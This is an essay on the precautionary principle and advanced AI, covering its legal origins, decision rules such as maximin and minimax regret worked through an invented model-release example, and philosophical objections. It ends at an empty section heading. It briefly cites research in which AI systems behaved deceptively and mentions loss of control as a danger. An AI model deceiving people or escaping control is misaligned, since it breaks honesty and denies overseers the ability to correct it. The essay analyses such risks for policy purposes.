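# The precautionary principle and advanced AI: how small risks compound and how they can be assessed

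## What the precautionary principle says and why it is applied to AI

The precautionary principle is a family of rules which hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay protective measures. Governments first wrote such rules for air pollution and other environmental damage, and later extended them to food safety and genetically modified organisms. Since at least 2018, writers on technology policy have argued that the rules should also cover artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI systems might cause serious and lasting harm before anyone could show how likely that harm was.

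The precautionary principle is popularly summarized as "better safe than sorry", which leaves out most of what people argue about. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites an academic count of at least 19 definitions. They mostly differ in how bad a possible outcome must be before the principle applies (the harm condition), how much evidence of the threat is needed (the knowledge condition), and what protective measure should follow (the remedy, which can be anything from monitoring to a ban). Depending on the definition, the principle could stop almost everything, by requiring bans on slight evidence of slight harm, or almost nothing, by requiring only a research project even after near-proof of catastrophe.

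### From clean air to Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The precautionary principle appeared in law before it was developed in philosophy. Under Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, the authorities no longer had to show that damage would occur to justify protective measures or a ban; a risk that was not too remote was enough. West Germany followed with the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight or precaution. The OECD dates the German principle to the Clean Air Act of 1970, while *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective* (Bobbert, 2025) dates it to the government's first environmental programme, of 1971, which committed the government to preventing future damage by planning instead of merely reacting to past damage.

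The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in 1979. He proposed a new basic duty to act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life, and a "heuristic of fear", which gives gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, objects that a ban on risking extinction, however unlikely, doesn't help anyone choose between options, because every available option carries some slight risk of extinction. Governments later signed texts much milder than Jonas's proposals.

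The idea reached English-language documents in 1982, according to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*. Ten years later, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists wrote a stronger version at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published it as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, when an activity raises threats of harm to health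 or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some of the causal links are not fully established scientifically, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof.

The two texts have different requirements, though people often cite them together. Rio bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. A government that does nothing because the measure costs too much, or because it has more urgent problems, has not broken Principle 15. Wingspread creates a duty to act. Rio also has a threshold of seriousness, which Wingspread lacks, and requires remedies to be cost-effective. Wingspread also requires the decision to be open and democratic, to include the people who might suffer the harm, and to cover the full range of alternatives, including not going ahead.

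The burden of proof is the most contested of these differences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the developer has to show safety to an agreed standard, whereas previously the public had to show danger to an agreed standard. It describes as a common misconception some critics' view that developers must prove complete safety, which would be impossible and so would stop all progress. Shifting the burden also gives firms a reason to study the safety of their products, an argument that clearly applies to AI companies. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, the firm may do better by not investigating the risks.

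Two years after Wingspread, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) took a middle course. The Commission would invoke the principle only after officials had identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the science as fully as possible, and found that the size of the risk remained uncertain. Measures must then be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, consistent with earlier measures, based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and open to review as evidence comes in. A ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but in other cases it is right to take no binding measure. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to demonstrate safety before sale. For other products, the Commission would consider shifting the burden of proof case by case, but refused to make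 this a general rule. Critics cited by the OECD complain that the Commission never said how much evidence is enough to trigger the principle, and that it assumed officials could easily undo a precautionary decision later. Both complaints seem fair, and they matter more for a technology that changes quickly.

### Four ways of not knowing

All these texts deal with uncertainty, a word that covers several conditions that call for different responses. The easiest to handle is what decision theory calls *risk*, where people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot can predict next month's error rate fairly well by checking a random sample of last month's answers, as long as customers keep asking similar questions.

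Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but have at best rough probabilities for them. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI model to help build a biological weapon, but there is no long record of past cases from which to calculate how often that will happen. *Ignorance* is worse, because people do not know all the possible outcomes. If millions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) begin to bargain and trade with one another, there are probably ways this could go wrong that nobody has thought of.

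*Deep uncertainty* is a broader term from policy analysis that covers disagreement as well as missing knowledge. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Forecasts of AI's overall effect on society are an example. In a 2018 article for Project Syndicate, Maciej Kuziemski noted that they ranged from minor disruption of the job market to human extinction. A comparison of 19 major studies found that forecasts of worldwide job losses alone ranged from 1.8 million to two billion. The forecasters must have had different ideas of what the technology would do, because noisy data does not produce a thousandfold gap.

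Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, accepts that an analyst can always produce a number, but argues that under uncertainty reasonable analysts will produce different numbers and no calculation can show which is right. He also identifies a separate problem, which he calls ambiguity, that more data would not solve. Much of the dispute over genetically modified crops was about what counted as harm, and whether it meant damage to health, to ecosystems, to rural livelihoods, or to farmers' control over their seed. The same problem arises with AI, where two people can agree on how many jobs a system will replace and still disagree about whether that is a harm.

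### Ordinary risk management and where it runs out

Regulators used ordinary risk management long before the precautionary principle, and they still use it for most hazards. Scientists first estimate what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. Officials then compare the possible responses, usually by cost-benefit analysis. In this analysis, they put a money value on each outcome of a response, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. They then pick the response with the highest expected net benefit.

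Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent an accident costing $500 million. If the chance of the accident is 1 percent, the safeguard saves $5 million in expectation and is worth buying. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it saves $500,000, which is less than it costs. This kind of cost-benefit analysis works well when the probability is well established. When one group of experts believes 1 percent, another believes 0.1 percent, and neither has data that could persuade the other, the result depends on which estimate the analyst uses.

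Bobbert distinguishes repairing damage after the fact, preventing a hazard that people already understand, and taking precautions against one they do not. Rules that protect people living near a nuclear plant from radiation are prevention because the danger is well known, while early limits on a chemical that is only suspected of causing harm are precaution. In AI, reducing a chatbot's measured error rate is prevention, and withholding a model because nobody can tell whether it would help someone make a weapon is precaution. The boundary is blurry because every science contains some doubt, as the European Commission has acknowledged.

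Defenders of ordinary risk management argue that a separate principle only adds confusion, because where probabilities exist, their method already gives heavy weight to a huge loss even when it is unlikely. This argument is strong for risk in the strict sense, but weak when the probabilities are missing. The method also relies on averaging over many similar events. Insurers can price car accidents and house fires because these happen every day, but they have nothing to average for a catastrophe that could happen only once. Risk assessment also often works less well in practice than in theory. Stirling points out that the early warnings about ozone depletion, mad cow disease and related diseases, and hormone-disrupting chemicals came from outside formal risk assessment.

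### False alarms and missed dangers

Anyone who acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes raise a false alarm by finding a danger that does not exist (a type I error, in statistics) and sometimes miss a danger that does (a type II error). For a given amount of evidence, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. Researchers normally guard more against false alarms, because an accepted false claim can mislead other scientists for years. Many defenders of precaution think that regulators should guard more against missed dangers, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe can kill people.

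Critics warn that systematically discounting reassuring evidence distorts people's picture of the world and may do more harm than good. The best answer is to assess the evidence without bias and apply caution when deciding how to act. Toxicologists routinely do this when they set a limit for people by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The divisor is a safety margin used until better data arrive, and using it doesn't require believing that humans are a hundred times more sensitive than rats.

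Some historical cases support those who fear missed dangers more than excessive precaution. The first credible warnings about asbestos date from 1898, but precautionary measures followed only about half a century later. Scientists recognised in the 1970s that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but governments did not act until the mid-1980s. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also reviewed the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. In many of them, regulators had never imposed any rule. Where they had, the rule was mostly narrow, cheap and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel attributes the pattern to politics, because the gains from going ahead are immediate and go to influential parties, while the harms are uncertain or distant.

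In the historical record, though, the victims of asbestos are easier to identify than the people whom a delayed technology would have helped. A false alarm about one technology can also mean missing the danger from another. Nuclear power is the hardest case for defenders of the precautionary principle. According to figures cited by the OECD, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. However much of that fall was due to precaution, one result was more burning of fossil fuels, and the OECD asks whether building more reactors would have been the truly precautionary choice, given climate change.

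### From crops to algorithms

The Wingspread group was concerned mainly with toxic substances, exhausted resources and damaged landscapes. In January 2000, governments agreed on a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity that gave precaution a central role in the trade in living modified organisms. The concern had shifted from pollutants with suspected victims to a new technology whose effects lay mostly in the future. In 2020, Munthe listed AI alongside nanotechnology and biotechnology as subjects to which ethicists apply the principle.

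Kuziemski's 2018 essay was an early call to make the precautionary principle part of AI policy. Kuziemski hoped that precaution would give weaker voices a say in a debate that companies dominated, move responsibility onto the creators of algorithms, and force firms and governments to consider more than one option. David Kyler, the director of an environmental group in the US state of Georgia, made a more recent call in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* (August 2026). Kyler asked for rigorous evaluation of dangers in advance, with controls aimed at generative AI, surveillance and weapons that operate without direct human control. Kyler quotes the Wingspread text without the word "fully", so it calls for measures even where causal links "are not established scientifically". This version requires much less evidence of harm before action is taken.

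Neither call follows from existing law. Principle 15 covers the environment, the Wingspread text adds human health, and the OECD notes that use of the principle outside environmental policy is contested. Kuziemski appeals to Rio but wants a shift of responsibility that only Wingspread contains. Extending the principle to AI therefore has to be justified on its merits, which four features of the technology make hard to judge.

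Developers replace AI models within months, so a finding may describe a system that few people still use. The Commission's plan to review measures as evidence accumulates works much better for a pesticide, which stays the same molecule while toxicologists study it for ten years. AI's possible benefits are also large, in medicine and science among other fields, and the people waiting for them would lose out if they were delayed. Munthe argues that every measure against one risk brings drawbacks and risks of its own.

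AI has caused no catastrophe on the scale that the most worried experts describe, and people disagree about what this proves. Kuziemski argues that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that AI is harmless. That is true, but it is equally true of any imaginable danger, which is why a UNESCO commission held that the principle should not apply to imaginary risks and must rest on a scientific examination. Kyler points to research in which AI systems have behaved deceptively. Such findings are a reason to take the threat seriously, but they are far from enough to estimate its probability.

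Finally, some of the harm may be irreversible. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that European officials can use the principle to stop the sale of a suspect product or order its withdrawal from the market. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, officials cannot recall the copies.

A risk that looks small in any single use of AI can grow with repetition. If people take the same risk across enough releases, uses or years, the harm becomes likely to happen at least once. The risk can also grow when systems are connected, because one failure can set off others.

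## How a precautionary rule turns a threat into a decision

To use a precautionary rule, someone must first specify its three parts: the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these a tripod and gives two sample versions of the rule. One would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. The other calls for a feasible substitute, if one exists, when there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to such harm. Both versions address the same harm, but the first would ban nearly every capable AI model, while the second might restrict only a few.

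Much of the argument about whether the precautionary principle covers AI is about what counts as a threat, how much evidence is required and what remedy should follow, which differ between versions of the principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) holds that human extinction from AI could, in theory, call for precautionary regulation because the scientific debate about it remains unsettled. That standard requires little evidence and leaves the remedy open. A California bill on the most advanced models relied on even less evidence, since its stated targets included models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist".

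### Matching the remedy to the threat

The economist Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, writes the three parts of a precautionary rule as variables. His rule is that if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, people should use a remedy more potent than R. The threat combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, and the evidence is how much anyone knows about either. Separating threat from evidence is useful because an expert can be very sure that a risk is small, or have only a vague idea of a risk that might be large.

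Randall wants a remedy both to protect people and to produce evidence about the threat and about which remedies work. The more regulators are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence he requires before they use it. On this view, a duty to report dangerous incidents with AI models needs little evidence to justify it, because regulators would learn a lot from the reports. A permanent ban needs much more, partly because regulators would learn little from it.

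Steel's version starts from the general idea that all precautionary rules share, which excludes decision methods that break down when the science is uncertain but doesn't select a policy. To get a usable rule, officials choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then look for the least demanding knowledge condition (how much must be known about a threat before the rule applies) that still lets them apply the rule consistently.

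Steel divides proportionality into two tests. *Consistency* means that when officials apply the rule to the dangers of its own remedy, it must not recommend against that remedy. *Efficiency* means that officials should choose the least costly remedy that passes the first test.

Suppose a government adopts a rule that any activity that might cause a catastrophe must stop, and orders a careful developer to withhold a model. Withholding it might let a careless rival take the lead and cause a catastrophe, so the rule also forbids withholding, and the remedy fails the consistency test. The government could require stronger evidence, such as a test in which the model gave real help with making a weapon. If it has that evidence about the model but only a conjecture about the rival, the revised rule supports withholding. If a release limited to vetted users would meet the same safety target at a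 lower cost, it is preferable on grounds of efficiency.

People can still disagree about whether the evidence about the rival is strong enough. The consistency test can't settle that, but it holds both sides to the same standard of evidence.

### Rules for action, for belief and for procedure

Randall and Steel mainly use the precautionary principle to guide action, but other writers use it as a rule about what to believe. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed that officials facing uncertain risks should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and worry less about whether those beliefs are likely to be true. An official who followed this advice might assume that a new model can help with cyberattacks until tests show that it can't.

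Procedural rules govern how people reach a decision, for example by excluding certain arguments or assigning the burden of proof. On one reading, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a rule of this kind, because it bars one argument for delay without choosing any measure. Peterson has also proposed a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed limit and leaves open the choice among the remaining options. Munthe's objection to Jonas applies here too, because Peterson's rule, read literally, would often exclude every option.

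People can count the same caution twice if they use both a cautious estimate and a cautious decision rule. If analysts raise their estimate of a danger to be safe, and officials then follow a rule that gives extra weight to the worst case, the result is more cautious than either group intended.

### Release, stage or withhold

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can't tell whether it is benign or dangerous. The developer can release it to everyone, stage the release by starting with a small group of vetted users, or withhold it. Staging gives up some of the benefit of a benign model because most people have to wait. If the model is dangerous, staging limits the damage because the developer can stop the release early. The payoffs below are invented and represent the net benefit to society.

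| Option | Model benign | Model dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stage | 70 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The options' worst outcomes are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the developer withholds. The developer only has to rank the outcomes, without knowing how far apart they are.

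*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best choice in each scenario and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the model is benign, the best choice is release, with a payoff of 100, so staging falls short by 30 and withholding by 100. If the model is dangerous, the best choice is withholding, with a payoff of 0, so staging falls short by 50 and release by 1,000. Staging has the smallest maximum shortfall, 50, so the developer stages the release. This rule requires numerical payoffs, which are hard to estimate for a catastrophe.

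*Expected value* also requires a probability. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, releasing it is worth 100 − 1,100p on average, staging is worth 70 − 120p, and withholding is worth 0. Releasing is best when p is below about 3 percent, staging is best between about 3 and 58 percent, and withholding is best above that.

Defenders of precaution have long disagreed about which of the first two rules expresses it. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. In Hansson's example, iron acetate might save a dying lake but would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. Minimax regret favors adding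 the chemical, while maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst case, a dead lake and harmed animals, can happen only if the chemical is added. Hansson accepts that result, though many people would find it strange to call it precaution.

Doing nothing can also have a bad worst case. Suppose a less careful rival will take the lead if the developer withholds the model, so withholding has a value of −300 in the dangerous case. The worst outcomes are now −1,000 for releasing, −50 for staging and −300 for withholding, so maximin now selects staging. Minimax regret still selects staging. Staging now has a higher expected value than withholding at every probability of danger, although full release is still best when that probability is below about 3 percent.

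Under maximin, the developer releases the model once the loss from withholding it exceeds 50, so the decision depends heavily on an estimate of what a competitor would do. A firm that wants to release its model has a motive to overstate that loss. The example also covers only one release, and the decision can change when the developer judges a series of releases together.

### How low the bar should be

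The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the release example, if the loss in the dangerous case is 1,000, full release has the highest expected value only when the chance of danger is below about 3 percent. If the loss is 10,000, that limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

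Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI have a heavier burden of proof than people who take it seriously. He borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would do far more harm than wrongly taking one seriously, so dismissing it requires very strong evidence. Price was mainly criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss such a serious risk with the certainty it requires.

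Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, to give a sense of scale. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The rate is a weak practical standard for AI because it comes from counting accidents over millions of flights, and no developer could collect a record like that for human extinction. Regulators who required proof that the risk was no higher than one in 10 million would in effect be banning the technology.

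Price asks only that people take the risk seriously and study it alongside AI's more immediate harms. A very low bar for action is easy to defend when the remedy is research or monitoring, but much harder when the remedy is expensive.

Even a very low bar has to exclude imaginary threats. In another version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the philosopher David Resnik requires a threat to be plausible but doesn't require a probability for it. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as that it fits accepted theory or resembles past cases.

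### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, since anyone who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a prize. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to special cases, using conditions taken largely from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot, and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks more sensible.

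Gardiner's four conditions are that people have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, that the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and that the threats are realistic. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) describes AI as a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin approach, without going through Gardiner's conditions.

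The case for applying a precautionary rule to AI is strongest on the requirement that the possible outcome be unacceptable, because no outcome is less acceptable than human extinction. Whether the threat is realistic is more contested, but Price is right that many of the field's leading scientists worry about it. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which a single developer often can't do. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, withholding one leaves the public exposed. A government that can restrain all the developers in its territory is better able to provide that guarantee, and governments acting together are better able still.

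The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no good basis for an answer. But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare, and that officials can often at least agree on a range. A range may be enough to make a decision. If everyone accepts that the chance of danger in the release example is between 5 and 50 percent, staging has the highest expected value across that range, and nobody needs maximin. If the range is 1 to 70 percent, expected value can't settle the question.

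Tokson cites experts who put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more, and argues that people can estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead there. But the better these estimates are, the weaker the case for a rule like maximin, which ignores probabilities. At 10 percent, expected value already favors staging in the example, and Tokson's conclusion that governments should regulate doesn't depend on maximin.

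The hardest condition for AI to meet is that people care little about the gains they give up by avoiding the worst case. Gardiner thought that climate policy met this condition because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, were manageable for the world economy. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Patients waiting for a new treatment, for example, would reasonably care about those gains.

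The economist Jonathan Aldred offers defenders of maximin a reading of the condition that people can satisfy even when the gains are large, as long as no gain could make up for the catastrophe. This reading is most convincing for extinction. But it also commits people to giving up enormous benefits to remove any realistic chance of extinction, however small, and few people seem willing to live that way.

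It is better to ask the question separately for each remedy. Staging gives up 30 of the 100 units of benefit from a benign model, and a few weeks of testing before release might give up much less. People could reasonably care little about losses of that size when the alternative might be a catastrophe, but not about losing all the benefits that a long ban on advanced AI would give up. So Gardiner's conditions support using maximin for precautions against the worst outcomes from AI when those precautions sacrifice little, but give little support to using it for a general ban.

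Sunstein comes close to this position. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. In one of his examples, allowing a technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires banning it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb the loss. In the original release example, withholding instead of staging the release gives up a possible gain of 70 to avoid a possible loss of 50. That is a poor trade unless the 50 stands for something people would refuse to accept for any gain.

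Steel instead objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Many decision rules recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when a precaution would require a large one. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single core and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule.

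*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a position between maximin and expected value, in which worse outcomes get more weight, but not all the weight, even when people know the probabilities. If the developer in the example counted the chance of danger double, the limit for full release would fall from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent, and the developer would withhold the model above about 29 percent instead of 58. Giving worse outcomes extra weight seems to fit how careful people behave. Its weakness is that two careful people could choose very different weights.

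### Whether the rule forbids everything

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein argues that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Regulation creates possible risks too, so such a rule forbids both regulating and not regulating. It would forbid an AI developer from releasing a model that someone might misuse, and also from withholding a model that might have saved lives.

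Some people defend rules this strong. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kaivanto (2025) quotes a "super-strong" version that keeps an activity banned until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that no criminal court requires such a high standard of proof. Sunstein's objection is decisive against such a rule.

Most versions of the precautionary principle require a serious threat. Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Past cases of delayed regulation suggest that these risks are usually unequal.

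A common fix is to ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. Steel shows that this doesn't solve the problem, because the precaution's own dangers may also pass the threshold. He also rejects Per Sandin's suggestion that people should judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. Sandin argues that when a doctor gives surgical patients antibiotics to prevent infection, the possible growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect.

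Steel's own solution is the consistency test, in which officials tighten the knowledge condition until it no longer covers the dangers of the remedy but still covers the threat. This avoids the contradiction, but sometimes no version of the rule will pass, and then the principle can't justify the remedy. That could easily happen in a race between AI developers, where the evidence that release is dangerous may be about as strong as the evidence that falling behind is dangerous.

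Critics add that a version weak enough to avoid paralysis is trivial, because no reasonable person demands full certainty before taking precautions. Steel answers that even the weak version excludes some methods, including any cost-benefit analysis that can't proceed without numerical probabilities. Not everyone in the AI debate follows it, either. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, opponents of regulation cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. Tokson was replying to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who hold that governments should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their claim is about when a state may use its power, which the weak version doesn't address, but in practice they would have governments wait.

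### Whether precaution conflicts with rational choice

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more technical objection. He proved two theorems to show that no version of the principle can satisfy a set of reasonable requirements for decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. The theorem that critics discuss most combines a modest precautionary rule with three other requirements:

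- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, people should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to lead to one.
- **Dominance.** People should not prefer an act if another does at least as well whatever turns out to be true.
- **Ordering.** People should be able to rank all their options without going round in circles.
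- **Trade-offs.** If a good outcome becomes less likely compared with a slightly worse one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

These four requirements contradict one another. Peterson gives up the precautionary rule because he finds the other three more reasonable.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of the incoherence argument but disputes its premises. Applying them requires a list of the possible outcomes, and many defenders think the principle matters most when no such list exists. He also argues that the trade-off requirement assumes ordinary benefits can always compensate for a bad outcome. Precaution denies this for some outcomes, so a precautionary rule will naturally contradict the requirement.

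Boyer-Kassem's third argument is that Peterson's precautionary rule considers only the most likely fatal possibility for each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear plant that engineers could repair in two ways. To add some numbers, suppose the first method kills the repair team if a certain fault is present, which has a 10 percent chance. The second kills the team if any of six different faults is present, each with a 4 percent chance, for a total of 24 percent. Peterson's rule compares 10 percent with 4 percent and so selects the second method, even though it is more likely to kill the team. No sensible defender of precaution would agree with that choice. After Peterson replied, Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained that nobody had yet shown the principle to be incoherent.

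The most important dispute is about trade-offs. The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who rejects trade-offs entirely, but then any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, outweighs any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) points out that most defenders don't want to be that absolute. They therefore need to exempt either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some threshold.

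Stefánsson proves that each exemption creates a problem, given a weak assumption about trade-offs and a technical condition. If the rule ignores small differences, it can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. If it ignores risks below a threshold, the best choices in each separate area may not be the best combination overall. A regulator then couldn't safely judge AI products one at a time and would have to evaluate together every product and policy it will ever consider, which is impossible.

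*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends Peterson's results to cases where people can't compare all the likelihoods or values involved, and mentions whether to slow AI research as one example of severe uncertainty. Its first theorem needs only two requirements. The precautionary requirement is that if two acts are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, neither is ruled out. The other is that, if everything else is equal, people should choose the act that makes a better outcome more likely. These requirements conflict when two AI models are equally dangerous but one is more likely to be useful. The precautionary requirement permits either model, while the other permits only the one more likely to be useful.

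When the dangers are equal, a defender can let usefulness decide, and Stewart concedes that some might. That reply doesn't work against Stewart's second formulation of the principle because it leaves out the clause about equal danger.

These theorems are a strong objection to any single precautionary formula meant to choose the right act in every case, but a weaker one to the principle as governments use it. Stefánsson notes that his results don't cover rules for belief or procedure, or situations in which people can't compare likelihoods at all. None of the theorems shows that withholding a particular model would be irrational.

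### Whether precaution adds anything

Defenders of ordinary risk management make the opposite complaint, that the principle is redundant where probabilities exist. Ordinary arithmetic did reproduce Price's low bar in the release example. The philosopher Greg Bognar goes further, arguing that where Gardiner's conditions hold, people can reach the same choice by treating every possibility as equally likely and maximising expected value.

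Sunstein considers that assumption arbitrary, and the release example shows why. If "benign" and "dangerous" are equally likely, staging is worth 10 on average and withholding is worth 0, so the developer stages the release. Suppose an analyst then divides "dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through loss of control", with the same payoffs. Treating all three possibilities as equally likely raises the chance of danger to two in three. Staging is now worth −10 on average, so the developer withholds the model, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

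Kaivanto's version of the redundancy argument is better because it explains when to wait. It compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping a safe technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing a dangerous one. Regulators should stop the technology if the first loss is small enough relative to the second, and allow it if the first is large enough. In between, they should wait and monitor, for example through a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out its product on a small scale for a limited time under supervision. The three responses roughly match withholding, releasing and staging.

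The width of the middle zone depends partly on how well scientists can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. If the public has stopped trusting science altogether, the middle zone disappears for the public, and each group demands a ban or a release according to its own view of the losses.

Kaivanto's model covers only weak precaution, where people accept trade-offs. For that kind, the redundancy objection is largely right in theory. The best reply is that an explicit duty of precaution could correct bad habits in practice, even if it contains no new mathematics. Ordinary risk management permits precaution without requiring it, and Randall argues that those who use it tend to ignore small probabilities of catastrophe and overweight immediate costs.

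### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All the calculations so far have assumed that the developer can list everything that might happen. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) offers a way to calculate when the list may be incomplete. The method adds one unnamed possibility, the *residual state*, which stands for whatever nobody has thought of. Each possibility also gets a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully the decision-maker thinks it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1.

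The decision-maker then multiplies the regret in each possibility by its degree of membership and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The same weighting doesn't work for maximin. If every outcome is good, multiplying the value of one by zero makes it the worst, so a possibility the decision-maker considers impossible determines the choice.

Nobody can know the payoffs in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on how much better one option might be than another. Suppose the developer from the original example must choose between staging and withholding, and fully accepts both "benign" and "dangerous" as possibilities. The largest regret is 50 for staging and 70 for withholding, so the developer stages the release. Now add the residual state, an unlisted possibility in which withholding would be better than staging by anything from 0 to 400.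 If its degree of membership exceeds 0.175, the weighted regret of staging exceeds 70, and the developer should withhold.

For Dominitz and Manski, the precautionary principle applies when one option looks better on the listed possibilities but is open to unpleasant surprises, while the other is safe. Their account answers Boyer-Kassem's complaint that formal treatments need a complete list of possibilities, and it uses precaution to handle a case that an ordinary calculation over known outcomes can't.

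The numbers are hard to choose. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that people may struggle to assign a degree of membership to something they can't describe, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can. The result also depends on the unlisted possibilities being mostly bad. If one of them could favour staging by more than 400, the developer should stage the release whatever the degree of membership. Unforeseen benefits from AI are about as easy to imagine as unforeseen disasters, so anyone who wants to withhold a model on these grounds has to explain why the disasters would be larger.

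## How small probabilities add up over many releases and years

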